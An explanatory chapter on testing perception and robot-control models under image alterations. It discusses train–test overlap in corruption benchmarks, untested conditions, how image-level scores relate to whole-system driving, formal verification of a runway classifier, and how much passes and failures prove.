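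An altered road image can be perfectly clear and still lack the information needed to steer correctly. *Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (Lambertenghi, Leonhard and Stocco, 2025) excluded rotated and mirrored road images for this kind of reason but kept images shifted sideways or vertically. A sideways shift makes a centred car look off-centre, so a network that steers back towards the apparent centre is responding sensibly to a misleading picture. The car may still leave the road, as it might with a camera knocked out of place. Such a failure shows that the system needs a check on its camera's position, which more training on shifted images might not provide.

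### Is the alteration new to the model?

Engineers usually leave the test corruptions out of the training, as Hendrycks and Dietterich asked users of ImageNet-C to do. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, showed that this may not be enough to keep the test independent of the training. They trained networks on small photographs overlaid with shifted copies of themselves or altered in other geometric ways. These networks did much better on motion blur than a network trained on clean images, despite never training on motion blur. Overlaid shifted copies look like a blur. Training with colour changes brought no such gain.

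To measure this resemblance, they ran images through an ordinary trained network and recorded the values in its last hidden layer, written f̂. They described an alteration t by the average change it causes in those values:

f(t) = average over images x of [f̂(t(x)) − f̂(x)]

They then defined the minimal sample distance between a training scheme and a test corruption:

MSD = min over a in A of ‖f(a) − average over c of f(c)‖

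Here A is a sample of 100,000 alterations from the training scheme, and c stands for random versions of the test corruption. The formula uses the closest training alteration because a network can learn to handle a corruption from only occasional examples. When Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the mixture was impulse noise.

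One study compared 512 training schemes, built from every subset of nine basic image alterations. For 12 of the 15 standard corruptions, the distance between scheme and corruption had a rank correlation above 0.6 with test error, so models trained with schemes closer to a corruption generally made fewer errors on it. Brightness was one of the three exceptions.

Next, they built a test set of unfamiliar corruptions called ImageNet-C̄ (pronounced "C-bar"). They chose the ten of 30 candidates that differed most from the corruptions in ImageNet-C, and set the severities so that both sets would be about equally hard for an ordinary network. The table shows error rates, in per cent, for ResNet-50 networks.

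| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on ImageNet-C̄ | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C̄ (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, performs almost the same as AugMix on ImageNet-C, but on the new set it keeps only an eighth of its gain. Without two of the ten new corruptions, the errors for Patch Gaussian and AutoAugment would be 57.2% and 57.3%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. The new set isn't simply harder, because three of five models whose robustness came mainly from other sources did better on it than on ImageNet-C.

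Training and testing on the same kinds of alteration is sometimes appropriate. If the company knows what noise its cameras produce, it should train on that noise, and a test with new photographs and new samples of the noise then estimates accuracy under that condition. To support a claim about unfamiliar damage, the test must use kinds of alteration that the engineers kept out of both training and development. Mintun and colleagues recommend dividing corruptions into validation and test sets, as researchers already do with images. AugMix kept about 60% of its gain on the new set, so training on some alterations can help with quite different ones.

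Many current vision models learned from hundreds of millions of web pictures, and testers often can't check what those pictures contained. *LAION-C* (2025) compared ImageNet-C with LAION-400M, a large web collection, and found that LAION-400M contains pictures resembling ImageNet-C's corrupted test images. The paper concludes that ImageNet-C no longer tests how such models cope with unfamiliar images, and it introduces highly artificial distortions that should be rare even on the web.

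Distortions that rarely appear in web photographs suit a test of general robustness, but cameras seldom produce them. A company that wants to know how a model handles images from a worn sensor is better off testing with realistic noise, even if the training data included similar noise, and limiting its claim to that noise.

### Do the tests include the conditions that matter?

A model can handle every altered image well and still fail in deployment because of something that altering images cannot imitate. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) changed the simulated LIBERO tasks in seven ways and tested ten robot policies. The table shows the average drop in success rate across all ten policies and the success rates of two of them.

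| Change | Average drop (points) | OpenVLA-OFT (% success) | π0 (% success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 97.1 | 94.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 62 | 59.7 | 15.8 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 37.2 | 6.6 |
| Image quality | 40 | 76.7 | 79.4 |
| Layout of objects | 30 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| Lighting | 30 | 85.8 | 79.6 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 81.5 | 61.0 |
| Background | 23 | 92.4 | 78.5 |

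The policy π0 scores 79.4% when image quality is changed, so it would pass a test with a pass mark of 75%, yet it almost always fails when the arm starts in a different pose. Fei and colleagues call the image-quality changes "sensor noise", but they consist of fog, the distortion of textured glass and three kinds of ordinary blur. None of these adds random variation to the pixels, so the score isn't evidence of how π0 would perform with a grainy sensor.

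Testers can imitate a camera that turns slightly on the spot by warping a stored picture, because new parts of the scene appear only at the edges. If the camera moves to a different position, surfaces come into view that the stored picture doesn't contain. A different starting pose changes both the picture and the movements the robot has to make. Testers need a simulator or a real robot to test a moved camera or a different starting pose.

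Some of the camera changes were large, placing the camera up to twice as far away or moving it 15° or more around the scene. Such changes may never happen in a factory where the camera is bolted to a steel frame, though the robot could easily start from another pose. The list of conditions to test therefore has to be based on the particular product, using sources such as maintenance records and an analysis of what could go wrong.

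Conditions also occur together. With OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues measured success under pairs of changes over 2,000 trials. Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one, and s₁₁ for the rate with both. Their measure of interaction is negative exactly when

s₁₁ / s₀₀ < (s₁₀ / s₀₀) × (s₀₁ / s₀₀)

A policy that retains 80% of its success under each of two changes alone would retain 64% under both if their effects were independent. In the reported tests, policies consistently retained less than independent effects would predict. Passing a noise test and a lighting test separately therefore doesn't establish that a policy can cope with a noisy camera in poor light.

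A company can respond to a failure by training on the missing condition, but this may help little with conditions unlike those in the training data. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful runs with altered scenes. Success with changed viewpoints rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training data included similar viewpoints, with camera angles 5° from those in the test. It included no changes to the starting pose, and success under those changes rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. This fits the finding about similarity in image classifiers, although changes to the starting pose may also be harder to learn.

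### Will the conditions occur as often as the score assumes?

Suppose the simulated conditions make up 90% of a system's use, and its accuracy on them is 95%. Nobody has measured the accuracy u in the remaining 10%. The overall accuracy is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × u

If a system is 95% accurate in the tested conditions, and those conditions make up 90% of its use, its overall accuracy is between 85.5%, if it is always wrong in the untested conditions, and 95.5%, if it is always right in them. In general, when the tested conditions make up a share w of use and accuracy on them is A, overall accuracy lies between wA and wA + (1 − w). The range is always 1 − w wide, however many images the testers use.

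| Share of use covered by the tests | Lowest possible overall accuracy | Highest possible overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 94.1% | 95.1% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 95.5% |
| 70% | 66.5% | 96.5% |

If a company needs 93% accuracy overall and its test covers 90% of use, it would have to show that the system is right at least 75% of the time in the untested conditions. That may be easy to believe if those conditions are mild, but the test provides no evidence for it.

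The calculation also assumes that the simulated conditions match the real ones. If real accuracy could be three points higher or lower than simulated accuracy, the range widens to 82.8–98.2%, not counting sampling error.

The 95% figure is an average, so it depends on how the testers weight the conditions. Fei and colleagues built their final benchmark from 14,000 candidate tasks, removed those that all or most of their models solved, and balanced the rest across types of change. That helps to separate models, but the resulting mixture isn't meant to match the conditions any particular robot will face. OpenVLA-OFT scores 69.6% overall. In a factory where the camera and starting pose never change, only the other five types of change matter, and the model's unweighted average on those is 82%. If half of all changes involved the starting pose and the other six types shared the rest equally,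 its average would be 55%.

Companies can estimate the weights from records of use, such as how often vehicles drive in fog or how many cameras are returned with faults. They can also reduce the share of images from untested conditions by rejecting unfamiliar images. Suppose a monitor rejects 80% of the images from untested conditions and 5% of the others. Images from untested conditions then make up about 2% of the accepted images. If accuracy on accepted images from tested conditions is still 95%, accuracy on all accepted images is between 92.8% and 95.1%.

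This narrower range depends on the monitor's 80% rejection rate, which the company can't measure in conditions it has no images of. It can estimate the rate using alterations it kept out of the monitor's development, but only by assuming that the unknown conditions are at least as easy to detect as those alterations.

### Does accuracy on images carry over to the whole system?

Lambertenghi and colleagues applied 32 types of image alteration to two driving tasks. In the first, a network called SegFormer segmented computer-generated street scenes, and they scored the results by intersection over union. In the second, a network called DAVE-2 steered a simulated car and controlled its speed from altered camera images. They trained a separate copy of DAVE-2 for each of two simulators, Udacity and Donkey Car.

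The car attempted ten roads at five strengths of each image alteration. An attempt failed if the car left its lane or hadn't finished after 200 seconds. With unaltered images, it completed every road in both simulators.

| Alteration | Segmentation score | Driving success, Udacity | Driving success, Donkey Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 100% | 100% |
| Snow | 0.64 | 30% | 96% |
| Greyscale | 0.66 | 66% | 88% |
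| Swapped, inverted or averaged colours | 0.50 | 24% | 82% |
| Contrast | 0.66 | 90% | 52% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.43 | 86% | 98% |
| Impulse noise | 0.41 | 96% | 100% |
| Poisson noise | 0.50 | 100% | 98% |

Snow hardly affected segmentation but caused 70% of the attempts in Udacity to fail. Impulse noise cut the segmentation score by more than a third, yet the car completed nearly every road. Across the 31 rows with results for both tasks, the average segmentation score has almost no correlation with driving success (0.09 in Udacity and −0.15 in Donkey Car).

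The image results come from SegFormer and the driving results from DAVE-2. The two networks have different designs, training data and tasks, and these differences account for some of the disagreement between image and driving results. A cleaner experiment would measure DAVE-2's steering error on stored images and compare it with how DAVE-2 drives. The results still show that a company can't use a segmentation test to approve a separate steering network.

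There is also reason to expect a gap when the network is the same. Suppose each wrong steering command moves a car 1 centimetre sideways, and nothing corrects it. At 20 frames per second, five seconds contain 100 commands. If the errors point left or right at random, they mostly cancel, and the car typically ends up about 10 centimetres off course. If they all point left, it ends up a metre off course. A single-image test that measures only the size of the errors would give both cases the same score. The cancelling of random errors may help explain why random noise did so little harm to the driving.

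Completing the road is also a coarse measure, because a car can finish without driving steadily. Under Gaussian noise in Udacity, the car completed 86% of its attempts, but the average jitter in its lane position on those attempts rose from 2.8% to 44.8%.

The obvious remedy is to test the whole system while software alters its camera images live. This limits which alterations can be used, since each has to finish before the next frame arrives. Lambertenghi and colleagues dropped zoom blur because it took about 96 milliseconds per frame and their limit was 33.

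Test results also depend on the simulator. Success rates for the same alterations correlated at only about 0.3 between Udacity and Donkey Car. Lambertenghi and his co-authors suggest that differences in physics are a likely cause, since Udacity simulates wheel friction and Donkey Car moves the vehicle directly. Single-image tests are still useful for finding weaknesses with few resources, but a company needs evidence from the complete system before it relies on those tests.

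### Proof instead of sampling

All the tests so far try a limited number of altered images, but formal verification can prove that no alteration within a given range changes a network's answer. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) applied formal verification to a prototype network from Airbus that sorts 32-by-32-pixel grey images into aircraft, vehicles, people and images with no object. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly (85.3%).

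For noise, they defined the range as every image x′ that differs from the original x by at most ε at each pixel:

|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i

For each image, the program Marabou searches for a point in this range where the network gives a different answer. It either finds one, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. A proof for one value of ε also holds for all smaller values, and a counterexample holds for all larger ones. Elboher and colleagues avoided 59% of the calculations by using this rule for noise and brightness together.

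They obtained results for 1,097 of the correctly classified images. With ε = 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, they proved 235 images safe, found counterexamples for 325 and left 537 undecided. With ε = 0.1, they proved only 14 safe. The network tolerated brightness changes much better. They proved 958 images safe when all pixels shifted together by up to 0.5.

A random test can miss every counterexample. For example, a toy classifier might add and subtract 1,024 pixel values and change its answer if noise moves the total by 5 in one direction. If noise can change each pixel by at most ε = 0.05, the worst possible noise moves the total by 1,024 × 0.05, or about 51. If each pixel instead gets an independent random error between −0.05 and 0.05, the total has a standard deviation of only 0.92, and the chance that it moves by 5 in that direction is about one in 30 million. A tester who tries 1,000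 random patterns will almost certainly see no error, and can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.3% of such patterns cause one.

A proof is stronger than any number of passed samples because it covers every pattern in the range, including stripes and other correlated noise. A counterexample can therefore be any pattern in that range and, like an adversarial attack, may bear little resemblance to the noise from an ageing sensor.

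However, the range can be smaller than it looks. Gaussian noise has no upper limit, and an image with 1,024 pixels will usually contain a few large errors. For 95% of noisy images to stay entirely within ε = 0.05, the standard deviation can be at most about 0.012, or 3 levels on the 0–255 scale. The weakest noise in the spatial reasoning test was five times that strong.

Each proof also applies only to one test image and its close neighbours. It doesn't cover a new photograph of another aircraft, so a company still has to test a sample of new scenes to find out how often the network is right on them. Computing time limits the method further. Elboher and colleagues allowed more than six hours for a single calculation and up to 80 hours for one image, with a network of only about 8,000 units. They call limited scalability a significant challenge and hope to verify larger networks with sharper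 images.

### Why failures and passes carry different weight

A failure under a realistic alteration exposes a weakness if the altered image still shows enough to determine the correct answer. One clear failure refutes the claim that the model copes with that condition. A pass doesn't establish whether the model would fail under a different condition such as fog, at another severity, or with two alterations at once.

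An invented example shows how much each test result should change a company's opinion of a model. Suppose 60% of candidate models are robust in real fog. A realistic fog test passes 90% of the robust models and 50% of the fragile ones. An unrealistic test passes 50% of the robust models and 40% of the fragile ones.

| Test | Chance that a model is robust after a pass | Chance that a model is robust after a failure |
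|---|---|---|
| Realistic fog | 73% | 23% |
| Unrealistic fog | 65% | 56% |

Before either test, the chance that the model was robust was 60%. A failure in realistic fog lowers that chance by 37 points, while a pass raises it by only 13, because half the fragile models also pass. A failure in unrealistic fog hardly changes it, since robust models fail that test about as often as fragile ones.

An unrealistic alteration can still be informative if it isolates the cause of a failure, as pure noise did for the radio network that relied on signal power. Engineers should look for that cause before they dismiss the failure or retrain the model.

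Passing several similar tests, such as those with Gaussian and shot noise, provides less evidence than passing the same number of dissimilar ones. After a pass, the road-sign company can claim that this version of the classifier reads at least 95% of signs like those in its test set under the kinds and strengths of noise the company simulated. To extend the claim to real ageing cameras, the company needs to test the classifier on photographs from some of them.
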